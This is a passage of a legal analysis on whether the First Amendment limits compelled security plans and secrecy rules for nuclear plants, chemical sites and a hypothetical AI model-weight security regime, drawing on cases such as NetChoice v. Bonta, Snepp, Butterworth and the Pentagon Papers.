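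*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is a closer precedent for security plans because it involved speech that the government required. Congress threatened to withhold federal money from universities that did not give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. A law school that emailed students about other recruiters' visits had to do the same for the military. The Court held that these emails were "plainly incidental" to the regulation of conduct, namely letting the recruiters in.

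A nuclear plant's security plan also governs conduct, because the licence requires the owner to carry it out. The plan doesn't require anyone at the plant to profess a belief about nuclear power.

But the emails in *FAIR* were a few lines about times and rooms, while a security plan can run to hundreds of pages, and the duty to write it is a separate legal requirement. A challenger would ask the court to consider that requirement by itself. The government would answer that the plan sets the terms on which the owner may run the plant, so the writing can't be separated from the conduct. That answer would be much weaker if the law required a company to write a plan but not to carry it out.

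### Factual disclosures

If a court rejected the argument about conduct, it would have to decide how strictly to review the requirement. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three possible tests. Strict scrutiny is the default, because a law that tells a company what to say regulates the content of its speech. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts apply the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny.

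The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include certain facts about fees in their advertisements. A disclosure rule passes this test if it requires only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and does not impose an undue burden.

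The Supreme Court limited the use of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. It also ruled against a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had shown only hypothetical harm.

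It is unclear how much disagreement makes a fact controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a city's warning about carrying a mobile phone in a pocket, although people disagreed about the danger of phone radiation. Later rulings rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

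A list of the people who hold keys to a pump room would easily count as factual and uncontroversial, but it is less clear that it would count as commercial speech. Judge Randolph, in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al*, stressed that *Zauderer*'s holding concerned the rights of "an advertiser" and the state's interest in preventing consumers from being deceived. Other judges have read the case more broadly, and courts have used it to uphold labels naming the country meat came from. But the government would find it harder to defend a secret security plan as information for consumers, because no customer may read it.

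### Confidential reports on harm to children

In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act to protect children online. Before a company offered a new online service that children were likely to use, it had to write a report on the risks to children. The report had to cover whichever of eight questions applied, such as whether the service could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before any child used the service. The state attorney general could demand a copy of the report, but it remained confidential.

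NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) wrote for a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The panel upheld a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocked enforcement of that part of the law while the case continued.

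California had argued that the reports were incidental to its rules on children's data, which is much the same argument the NRC might make about a security plan. The judges found instead that the provision's main effect was to make companies speak, and that the state couldn't protect it from challenge by passing it together with rules about conduct.

The state also relied on the fact that the public would never see the reports. The judges replied that California had cited no authority showing that confidentiality made the First Amendment irrelevant. They pointed to *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors.

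Keeping the report confidential could not solve the problem because the company still had to form an opinion and write it down. California gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject. To say whether this puts the student at risk, a company must decide which material about eating disorders is harmful. It must then take steps to keep that material away from children. The judges said this made companies into censors for the state, and that would be true no matter how many people read the report.

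The panel applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have used methods that restricted speech less, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters and teaching parents to use them. It accepted that confidentiality might reduce the burden on companies, but said it might also make the reports less useful for informing the public about how companies used children's data. Confidentiality would not undermine a security plan in this way, because the plan's purpose is to let a regulator check the defences.

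The law professor Eric Goldman, who had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), he predicted that it would help invalidate other laws that require companies to assess risks, including AI laws.

The opinion only partly supports him. Smith called a similar worry about other assessment laws "misguided" and wrote that a duty to measure and report certain types of risk "might not create a problem". Smith contrasted the children's law with an older California privacy law, which required companies handling large amounts of personal data to count the requests they received to delete or correct it. The panel also left open whether California could require a shorter report limited to matters such as the collection of children's sensitive personal information.

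The panel sent the rest of the case back to the trial court, which blocked enforcement again in March 2025 in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

### Public reports on content moderation

Nineteen days after the *NetChoice* ruling, the same three judges decided a case about a different California law. It required large social media companies to make public reports twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and the distribution of controlled substances. They also had to describe their policies on these subjects and provide figures on the posts they had flagged. A company that left out or misrepresented required information faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

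X Corp., which owns the social media platform X, sued and lost in the trial court. The judge applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to report their existing policies. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) rejected that reasoning on appeal. A company that explains what it counts as racism or misinformation is giving its view on a political dispute, even if that view is already in its rulebook. A company with no definition would have to say so, which would also reveal a position.

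California called the law a transparency measure, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He gave the example of a law that made a company publish its managers' political affiliations. Some customers might use that information to choose a platform, but that would not make it commercial speech. The panel applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that the law could survive it. The panel ordered the lower court to block the requirement to report on the listed subjects.

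The judges did not decide whether the law's plainer requirements were valid. A company had to provide its terms of service and describe how it enforced them, including when a human reviewed automated decisions and how the company responded to users' complaints. None of these requirements concerned a particular kind of content. A security plan's account of who can open a server room is much more like them than like a definition of hate speech.

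The companies won both *X Corp.*, where the public could have read the reports, and *NetChoice*, where only officials would have read them. In each case, the state had demanded opinions about contested speech.

### Filings that only an agency sees

A company that must give an agency only facts has a weaker claim. Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund, bought shares in companies and pressed their managers to make changes. Once it held more than $100 million in securities, it had to list its holdings every quarter for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes these lists unless it grants an exemption or agrees to keep them confidential.

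The fund feared that publishing the list would drive up the price of shares it still wanted to buy, so it asked the SEC to keep the list secret. But it refused to give the SEC the list. The SEC denied the request in 2010, and the fund took the case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

*Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brown, 2011) upheld the fund's duty to give the list to the SEC, but did not rule on publication because the SEC might still agree to keep the list private. The SEC was the fund's only audience, and Judge Brown compared the filing to an income tax return. The government needed only a rational reason for the requirement and did not have to pass strict or intermediate scrutiny. *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court* (Stride, 2011) reported that the Supreme Court refused to hear the fund's case in June 2011.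 That refusal left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

This is probably the best precedent for a compulsory security plan. The NRC also needs detailed information to do its job, and a leak could damage the company. But the audience was only one of Brown's reasons. She also noted that courts give the government more leeway in securities regulation, and that the fund's managers did not have to endorse any position they opposed.

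The same court showed in 2014 that companies can win when the required statement carries a moral judgement. The SEC had required companies to state, in a report to the agency and on their websites, when their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The phrase referred to minerals whose sale might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. According to *name and shame no more* (2014), a commentary on the ruling, the court reasoned that calling a rule "securities" regulation could not justify forcing companies to disclose their directors' political ideologies.

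It has also become harder to defend a disclosure rule on the grounds that only officials will see the information. The Supreme Court's 2021 case about charities came ten years after *Full Value*, and the Court considered donor lists again in 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs pregnancy centres. On 29 April the Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, notes that the Court repeated an earlier warning that such demands can discourage people from supporting a group even if only officials will see their names.

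That ruling probably does little to help a company that objects to writing a security plan. Mealey's *In Unanimous Reversal, High Court Finds Injury To Associational Rights* (2026) describes the holding as one about standing, the right to bring a case. The ruling did not set a new test for factual reports by businesses. The Court was also concerned with freedom of association, and a description of a plant's alarms doesn't reveal who supports a cause.

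A ruling by one appeals court does not bind another. An AI company that sued in California could cite *NetChoice* as binding law, while the government could cite *Full Value* only as a ruling the court may choose to follow.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The Ninth Circuit now has a case about an AI law, California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted work.

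xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explained, the company argued that the law forced it to speak and to give up trade secrets.

In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they could help customers choose between models. For example, a customer with a medical question might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside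 cases about misleading advertisements. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually but had not shown that it was likely to.

xAI appealed. California told the appeals court in July that the law covered "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also took the state's side. In a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

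The decision could affect other laws that make AI companies publish information, such as California's SB 53, which covers safety frameworks, but it may matter less for confidential security plans. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers reading the summaries, so even if California won completely, the ruling would not establish that a document written only for a regulator is commercial speech. If xAI won because its summaries revealed too much to competitors, a confidential filing might avoid that objection. A regulator would have more reason to worry if the court applied strict scrutiny to laws requiring factual descriptions of an AI system, even when those descriptions inform customers.

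### Two requirements for an AI company

Suppose Congress sets up an agency to protect the most powerful AI models from theft. Each developer must file a confidential plan with the agency and carry it out. The form for the plan includes the items "Describe how you control access to model weights" and "Give your opinion on which outputs are harmful."

A company might answer the access question by saying that 14 engineers can copy the weights, that each needs a physical key and a colleague's approval, and that the system records every copy. An inspector could check all of this. The company would also have to keep the controls working, so the written plan would be tied to conduct, as at a nuclear plant. *Full Value* supports this kind of demand, and the Ninth Circuit's objections in *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* do not fit it well.

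The access question would probably survive intermediate scrutiny too, since preventing the theft of dangerous technology is an important interest and an agency can hardly judge controls it knows nothing about. The outcome under strict scrutiny would be harder to predict. The company could propose inspections without a written plan, and the agency would have to explain why inspections work better when inspectors can compare the site with a plan.

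The question about harmful outputs would be highly vulnerable to a legal challenge, at least in the Ninth Circuit. To answer it, the company would have to decide whether a chatbot's remarks about immigration, religion or a current war do harm. This is very close to what California demanded in *NetChoice*, and keeping the answer confidential would not help. If the law also made the company block the outputs it had named, it would resemble California's even more closely.

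Many questions would be harder to classify as fact or opinion. The agency might ask how likely an employee is to steal the weights. The answer would be an estimate, but so were parts of the vulnerability assessments that chemical companies wrote under CFATS. The Ninth Circuit objected to compelled opinions about speech, not to every estimate of risk, and few people hold political views about server-room security. A company could still cite the cancer-warning cases and argue that experts disagree about the danger. But those cases involved mandatory public warnings on companies' own products, and a private estimate for a regulator would not make the company warn anyone.

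Test results are a harder case. Suppose a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent. The agency could safely ask who may read the results and where the company stores them. If it asked which of the model's answers about chemistry were too dangerous to publish, the company would have to judge content. A court would be more likely to uphold a question about something measurable, such as whether the model gave a complete, working method, but it might still see that as a question about speech.

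If one question were unconstitutional, a court would not necessarily strike down the whole form. To get a law struck down in all its uses on First Amendment grounds, a challenger must show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the valid ones. NetChoice could show this for the children's reports because every company had to consider harmful content. If nine of the agency's ten questions were about locks, keys and networks, a court could block the tenth and leave the others in force. Congress could make that more likely by including a clause, which California's children's law lacked, saying that the remaining questions should survive if a court rejects one.

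## Restricting disclosure by companies and insiders

Even if the government can make a company write a security plan, it may not be able to silence everyone who knows what the plan contains. Courts have given the government the most freedom to restrict people who learned information only because they accepted a duty of confidentiality or took part in a confidential process, and have been more protective of people who already knew the facts.

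Suppose the fence alarm at the invented plant with two cooling pumps missed 6 of its 40 tests last year, and three speakers want to say publicly that it fails too often. The company that owns the plant knows about the failures from its maintenance records and wants to embarrass the manufacturer into replacing the alarm. A guard knows about them from his shifts. An expert working for local residents read the test results in a protected report that NRC staff let her see during a licensing hearing.

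A remark that the plant's security "needs work" is probably too vague to be SGI. A statement that the north fence alarm misses anyone who crawls is almost certainly SGI. "The fence alarm fails too often" falls between the two. If the NRC treated it as SGI and threatened each speaker with a fine, arguments about whether the First Amendment allows the fine would have to come from cases about other kinds of secrets, because no court appears to have decided the question.

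### People who accepted a duty of silence

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later received about $60,000 in advances for a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam, which he published without showing the CIA the manuscript. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had to submit future writings for review and give the government his profits from the book.

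The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that Snepp's book contained no classified information. He lost anyway, because he had broken his promise to let the CIA review it before publication. The majority called the agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest, a much easier test to meet than strict scrutiny. In a footnote, it added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a signed agreement. It expected that if the CIA and an author could not agree about a passage, the CIA would have to ask a court to stop publication.

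Three justices dissented, arguing that a book containing no secrets had not harmed the confidentiality the agreement was meant to protect. The ruling still has critics. Just Security's *Prepublication Review and the Quicksand Foundation of Snepp* calls the government's review process a "mammoth system of prior restraint" that affects millions of people.

In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal judge's conviction for disclosing a secret wiretap, even though the wiretap's authorisation had expired by the time he disclosed it. The Court reasoned that people who voluntarily take on a duty of confidentiality get less First Amendment protection than members of the public who have not agreed to one. It set no special procedure for such cases, but the law it upheld punished only people who meant to obstruct a wiretap.

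#### The guard

The NRC would argue that the guard is much like Snepp and the judge. He chose a job that depends on trust, passed an FBI check and handled documents whose first page warned of penalties. An attacker could also use what the guard wants to say, whereas the government never claimed in court that Snepp's book contained a secret.

The guard could reply that Snepp worked for the government, and courts let the government control its own staff more tightly than it can control the public. The NRC regulates the guard's employer but does not employ him. He may have promised the company he would keep quiet without promising the government anything. The law in *Aguilar* required an intent to obstruct, while the NRC can seek a civil penalty from a guard who only wanted to get the alarm fixed. He could also note that the government did not dispute Snepp's general right to publish unclassified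 information, and SGI is unclassified. The NRC would answer that Congress has authorised restrictions on this kind of unclassified information.

The NRC probably has the better argument while the alarm is still faulty, especially if the guard explains how it fails. Its argument would be much weaker once the plant had replaced the alarm. It would also be weaker if the guard said only that managers had ignored six failed tests, because the public would learn more about the managers than about the fence.

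The SGI rules are less strict than Snepp's agreement in that the guard doesn't have to submit his memoirs to the NRC before publishing them. But if nobody reviews the manuscript, he bears the risk of misjudging which passages are protected.

The same reasoning covers a contractor who repairs the alarm, but she may also know about its faults from other work. Suppose she services the same model at shopping centres and has seen it fail in heavy rain. She didn't learn this through her access to the plant, so she has a strong claim to say that the model is unreliable, though her claim to say that the plant uses it is much weaker.

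#### The hearing expert

The case closest to the expert's situation began when the leader of the Aquarian Foundation, a small religious group, sued two newspapers for defamation over articles about him. The newspapers asked for the names of the group's donors and members. The trial judge ordered the group to provide much of this information but barred the newspapers from publishing it or using it for anything except the case.

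In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an order barring newspapers from publishing a donor list they had obtained through pretrial discovery. The newspapers argued for a test close to strict scrutiny, but the justices unanimously chose a more lenient one, much like intermediate scrutiny. They asked whether the order served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and limited speech no more than necessary. The newspapers had no First Amendment right to see the donor list. They got it only because the trial court's rules forced their opponent to hand it over, and the court could stop them from abusing those rules.

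The Court upheld the order because the trial judge had found good cause for it, it applied only to information exchanged before trial in a civil case, and it left the newspapers free to publish the same facts if they learned them elsewhere. The Court did so even though it accepted that the public might have an interest in most or all of the information.

The expert also saw the test results only because a legal process gave her access. The NRC could add that if it couldn't attach conditions to access, it would show protected reports to fewer people, and she would have less information. In the Catawba case, Edwin Lyman accepted such an order in return for seeing some of Duke Energy's security documents.

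She has two good replies. First, the order in *Seattle Times* dealt with a private lawsuit before trial, while a nuclear licensing hearing is about whether the government should allow something that could endanger her clients. Second, SGI has no general expiry date, so her duty could last for years after the hearing ends. A court might accept these arguments and lift the restriction once the plant has repaired the alarm, but it would be less likely to let her publish the results immediately.

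Her position would be better if she had learned about the fault independently, for example by buying the same model, testing it in her own laboratory and finding that it misses crawling intruders. An order like the one in *Seattle Times* would let her publish that finding. But the SGI regulation has no general exception for independently discovered facts, and it covers people who "produce" protected information. If she named the plant that used the alarm, the NRC might try to apply the regulation to her own research, and *Seattle Times* would not support the NRC in doing so.

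### People who already knew

Michael Smith, a reporter in Charlotte County, Florida, was investigating alleged misconduct in the local prosecutor's office and sheriff's department. A special prosecutor called him to testify before a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges. Florida law barred witnesses from ever revealing their testimony. After the grand jury finished, Smith wanted to write about what he knew, but the special prosecutor's staff had warned him that he could be prosecuted if he revealed his testimony.

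In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed a grand jury witness's right to speak against Florida's interest in secrecy. A state can punish someone for publishing lawfully obtained, true information about a matter of public significance only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The Court unanimously held that Florida could not stop a witness from disclosing his own testimony after the grand jury's term had ended.

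Florida's reasons for secrecy were weak once the investigation had ended. There was no longer a risk that someone would warn a suspect to flee, and the state already had laws against witness tampering. Most other states managed without a similar ban. The Court also saw that officials might abuse the law to silence people who knew about their misconduct, by calling them to testify.

But the decision left in place the ban on revealing another witness's testimony. A witness who learned something inside the grand jury room could still have to keep it secret.

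#### National security letters

Later cases involved companies that did learn their secrets from the government. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records, such as names and billing details, from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. It can also forbid the company to tell anyone about the letter.

In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an earlier version of this law. The judges did not settle whether full strict scrutiny applied. They required the government to show a good reason to believe that disclosure was reasonably likely to cause harm, and held that courts could not treat an official's word as conclusive. They also found the law unconstitutional unless the government itself started a court case when a company objected. They gave it 30 days to do so and suggested that the court then decide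 within 60 days.

Congress changed the law in 2015, and CREDO and CloudFlare, two companies that had received letters, challenged the new version. The Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Letter* (2022), an amended version of a 2017 opinion, applied strict scrutiny because the disclosure ban covered speech on one subject, but it ruled for the government. Judge Ikuta's opinion relied on the law's limits, including requirements that a senior official certify a specific harm for each recipient and that the FBI reconsider each ban. Judges could also order further reviews.

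Some of these limits had already helped the two companies. The FBI removed or narrowed two of the bans in the case when it closed the relevant investigations.

The companies also argued that the law needed the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Under *Freedman*, an official can block speech only briefly before a court reviews the decision, the review must be prompt, and the government must go to court and prove its case. Ikuta doubted that these requirements applied, because the letter was information "generated by the government". She didn't have to decide, since the 2015 law met them all. Chief Judge Murguia agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that she considered the ban a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional.

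#### Twitter's surveillance report

Twitter wanted to tell its users how many national security letters and foreign intelligence surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013, either exactly or in ranges as narrow as 25. The FBI blocked those parts of Twitter's draft report, and the company sued in October 2014. Federal law now lets companies publish such numbers only in ranges at least 100 wide. The lowest range always starts at zero, so a company that has received nothing can't say so.

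The government also won under strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). Judge Bress accepted that hostile groups would learn from precise numbers which services the government was watching and which were safe to use. He relied heavily on classified statements that Twitter's lawyers could not see. One of the lawyers had passed a background check for access to classified material, but the government said he had no need to know.

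This time the judges had to decide whether the *Freedman* safeguards applied, and they held that the safeguards did not. Twitter was "restrained only in speaking about information it received from the government", a restraint the panel thought less dangerous than ordinary censorship. The panel rejected the Second Circuit's contrary reasoning in *Doe*. Twitter still had a right to a fair process, and the government had to prove its case, but Twitter had to bring the suit. The ruling came more than eight years after Twitter sued. The Supreme Court then declined to take the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Twitter v. Garland* (2023).

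The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Twitter in court, thought the judges had deferred far too much to the government. It warned that the ruling could help officials censor other "unwilling participants in government investigations".

#### The owner's own plan

The plant owner is the hardest of the three speakers to classify. CREDO, CloudFlare and Twitter knew about the FBI's demands only because the FBI had sent them, but the owner bought its alarm, ran the tests and kept the records, so it knew without the NRC's help that the alarm had missed six tests. It would presumably have done much of this work without any duty to write a plan.

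On this point the owner looks more like Smith in Florida. The NRC can't easily argue that a fact becomes the government's secret because the company had to write it down. If that argument worked, officials could silence a critic by requiring a report on the subject of the criticism, which is close to the abuse that worried the Court in *Butterworth*.

Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Butterworth* distinguished what a witness knew from the fact that the witness had told it to the grand jury. He thought the state might have good reasons to keep the second secret, because its own proceedings had created that information. With a security plan, the government's interest is in keeping the first secret. The NRC would hardly mind if the owner said, "We told the NRC about our alarm tests," but it wants to stop the owner from revealing how the alarm performed.

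Some of the plan fits the surveillance cases better, because the owner learned the assumed number of attackers and their weapons from the NRC's adversary characteristics document. The NRC would have a much stronger case for stopping the owner from repeating those details than for stopping it from discussing its own alarm. But a single page might include both the kind of attacker the alarm must detect and the fact that the alarm failed six tests, so a court might have to separate the two.

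The NRC's best argument is that disclosure could do more harm here than in *Butterworth*, where the investigation was over and Florida's remaining concerns were mainly about people's reputations. Knowledge of a faulty alarm remains useful to attackers until someone replaces the alarm, regardless of who discovered the fault. The owner also chose a business in which a successful attack could injure its neighbours, and it accepted the security rules when it took the licence. That choice supports the NRC's position but isn't decisive, because the First Amendment limits the conditions the government can attach to a licence.

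A court applying strict scrutiny would probably accept that preventing sabotage is a compelling interest. It would then ask whether a narrower rule could work as well. The SGI rules mostly lack the limits that helped the national security letter law survive in court.

| | National security letter ban | SGI duty on the plant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A senior FBI official, for each recipient | The NRC, mostly by type of information, with company staff often marking the documents |
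| Finding of harm | A reasonable likelihood of one of four listed harms | Significant harm to health, safety or security, usually decided in advance for a whole type |
| Going to court | The government must apply within 30 days if the company objects | No similar duty on the NRC |
| Later review | After three years and when the investigation closes, with more if a judge orders it | No fixed date |
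| Source of the secret | The FBI | Often the owner itself |

The owner could use the missing limits to argue that the SGI rule is too broad. The NRC could reply that it can't sensibly make a separate finding for every wire and camera at every plant, and that a mistake could kill people. It could also cite section 147's requirement to keep restrictions to a minimum. A court might use that requirement to avoid the constitutional question, ruling that the owner may say the alarm is unreliable but may not reveal how to get past it.

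That would be a sensible result in many cases, though even the general statement could help someone choosing between plants. The NRC could probably justify a ban on disclosing the technical details until the owner had fixed the alarm, but it would struggle to justify a permanent ban on saying that the old alarm had been bad.

### Employees who report wrongdoing

A guard who knows about a broken alarm might not care about publicity if someone would fix the alarm. Whistleblower laws give him another way to report the problem, but how well they protect him depends on what kind of employee he is and whom he tells.

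#### A statute or a regulation

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights. In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed air marshals on a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. After his supervisors failed to act, he told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA reversed the decision within a day. The agency fired him in 2006 after learning he was the source.

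The TSA's regulations banned disclosing "sensitive security information", a category similar to SGI. But a federal whistleblower law protected employees who revealed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, unless the disclosure was "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a regulation counted as "law".

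The Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute, so Chief Justice Roberts concluded that "law" alone did not include regulations. The government also pointed to the statute behind the TSA's rules, but Roberts replied that this statute did not itself prohibit any disclosure and only required the agency to write regulations that would. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that an order from Congress to ban certain disclosures counted as a prohibition. The government warned that the ruling would make leaks more likely, but Roberts left that problem to Congress and the President.

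The case interpreted a statute and did not decide what the First Amendment protects. It helps only federal employees, so the guard can't use it, but an NRC inspector who told a reporter about the alarm might be able to. Section 147 also directs an agency to write regulations or issue orders, so the inspector could argue that it prohibits nothing by itself. The NRC would reply that section 147 defines the protected information in more detail and sets penalties for breaking the rules. No court appears to have settled the point. Congress could settle it by putting the ban in the statute itself.

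#### Guards at nuclear plants

The main law protecting the guard is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which covers employees of nuclear plants and their contractors. An employer may not punish a worker for reporting a suspected violation to the employer or the NRC, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about nuclear safety before Congress or in a legal proceeding.

Suppose the guard reports the six failed tests to the NRC and the company fires him a month later. He has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and he must show that his report contributed to the firing. The company can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, perhaps for sleeping on duty. If he wins, he can get his job back with lost pay. NRC regulations also bar the company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop him from going to the NRC.

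The law does not expressly protect a guard who takes the same test results to a newspaper. Even if a judge found that it did, the law would protect him from his employer but not necessarily from an NRC penalty for disclosing SGI.

The NRC could defend the secrecy rule by pointing to this channel, since a guard who can safely report a danger has less need to publish it. That argument is strong if the NRC responds to reports, but weak when the complaint is about the NRC itself, as in the 1998 dispute over mock attacks. The protection for testimony to Congress helps in such cases, but a committee may not have time to look into a single faulty alarm.

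The other two speakers need these protections less. The expert doesn't work for the plant, but she can raise the test results in the closed part of the hearing. The owner can report the fault to the NRC and usually has the power to fix it.

#### Guards at chemical sites

Congress gave workers at high-risk chemical facilities a similar but narrower protection in 2014, in section 625 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. DHS had to provide a way to report security violations and keep whistleblowers' identities confidential. An owner could not fire or otherwise punish an employee for reporting a violation. The section also preserved employees' rights under other whistleblower laws, but it did not create a general right to give a facility's security plan to the press.

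That protection lapsed with the rest of the programme. CISA also regards the secrecy rule as inactive, so a guard at the hypothetical warehouse who told a reporter about a broken fence alarm today would probably have more to fear from his employer than from the government.

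## Restricting the press and withholding records

The guard who tells a newspaper about the faulty alarm accepted a duty of silence when he took the job, but the reporter did not. Courts give the government broad power to keep the information from her, but little power to act against her once she has it.

### Publishing a leak

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the history, had copied it without permission. The government sued to stop the *Times* and later *The Washington Post*. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers less than three weeks after the first article appeared. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. Justice Stewart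 wrote separately that the government could block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice White also voted for the newspapers but thought the government might still be able to prosecute them after publication.

Later cases dealt with penalties. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), Virginia had fined a newspaper's publisher $500 for naming a judge whom a state commission was confidentially investigating. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, although it accepted that the commission could keep its work confidential. The Court reasoned that Virginia could prevent leaks by handling its secrets more carefully, and that more than 40 states with similar commissions had managed without prosecuting outsiders.

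*Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) set the "highest order" test that the Court later used in *Butterworth*, the grand jury case. Two West Virginia newspapers had named a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate after learning his name from witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to name an accused juvenile without a judge's approval. The Court held that protecting the boy's anonymity could not justify punishing a newspaper for publishing true information it had obtained lawfully. The law also protected him poorly, because it let radio stations broadcast his name.

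In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), somebody had illegally recorded a mobile phone call in which a Pennsylvania teachers' union leader talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. A radio host, who had no part in the recording, played it on air. Federal law banned disclosure by anyone who knew, or had reason to know, that a recording was illegal. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law could not be applied to the host, because the call concerned a public matter. But two of the six justices in the majority joined on narrow grounds, stressing that the call contained a threat of violence, which the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping private.

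Suppose the guard gives a reporter two pages from the invented plant's files. One shows that the fence alarm failed 6 of its 40 tests, and the other gives the guards' arrival times. Under the SGI rule, the reporter has "acquired" protected information and must keep it from anyone who lacks authorised access. But the Supreme Court cases suggest that she could report that the alarm often fails, because this is true, important to the neighbours and of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know how the alarm fails.

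The guards' arrival times are a harder case, because preventing sabotage may well be an interest of the highest order and readers can judge the plant's managers without knowing the exact times. The NRC would still have to explain why the plant couldn't change its response plan instead. To get an injunction under Stewart's test, the government would also have to show that publication was sure to cause immediate damage, even though nobody could know whether an attacker would read the article.

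The NRC could argue that the reporter had not obtained the pages lawfully, because she had no need to know and had not passed the required checks. If that argument always worked, an agency could end the press's protection by making it illegal to receive its secrets. But the Supreme Court left some room for the argument in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), when it said that the government may sometimes forbid people to acquire sensitive information from private parties without consent. Publishing information acquired that way would then fall outside the *Daily Mail* rule. This exception could cover a plant's security plan, which is usually held by a private company.

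The "should reasonably know" test made the CVI rule fairer to outsiders, but the wiretap law in *Bartnicki* had a similar test, and the Supreme Court still held that applying that law to the defendants violated the First Amendment. CISA's standard cover sheet for CVI told readers that by accepting the document they agreed to follow the rules. A reporter who opened an envelope with this sheet on top probably would not have made a promise like the one Frank Snepp made to the CIA.

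No court appears to have decided whether either rule can bind the press.

### Threats and subpoenas

Neither the NRC nor DHS appears to have fined a publisher or won an injunction against one for disclosing SGI or CVI. The closest known cases both concern Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City.

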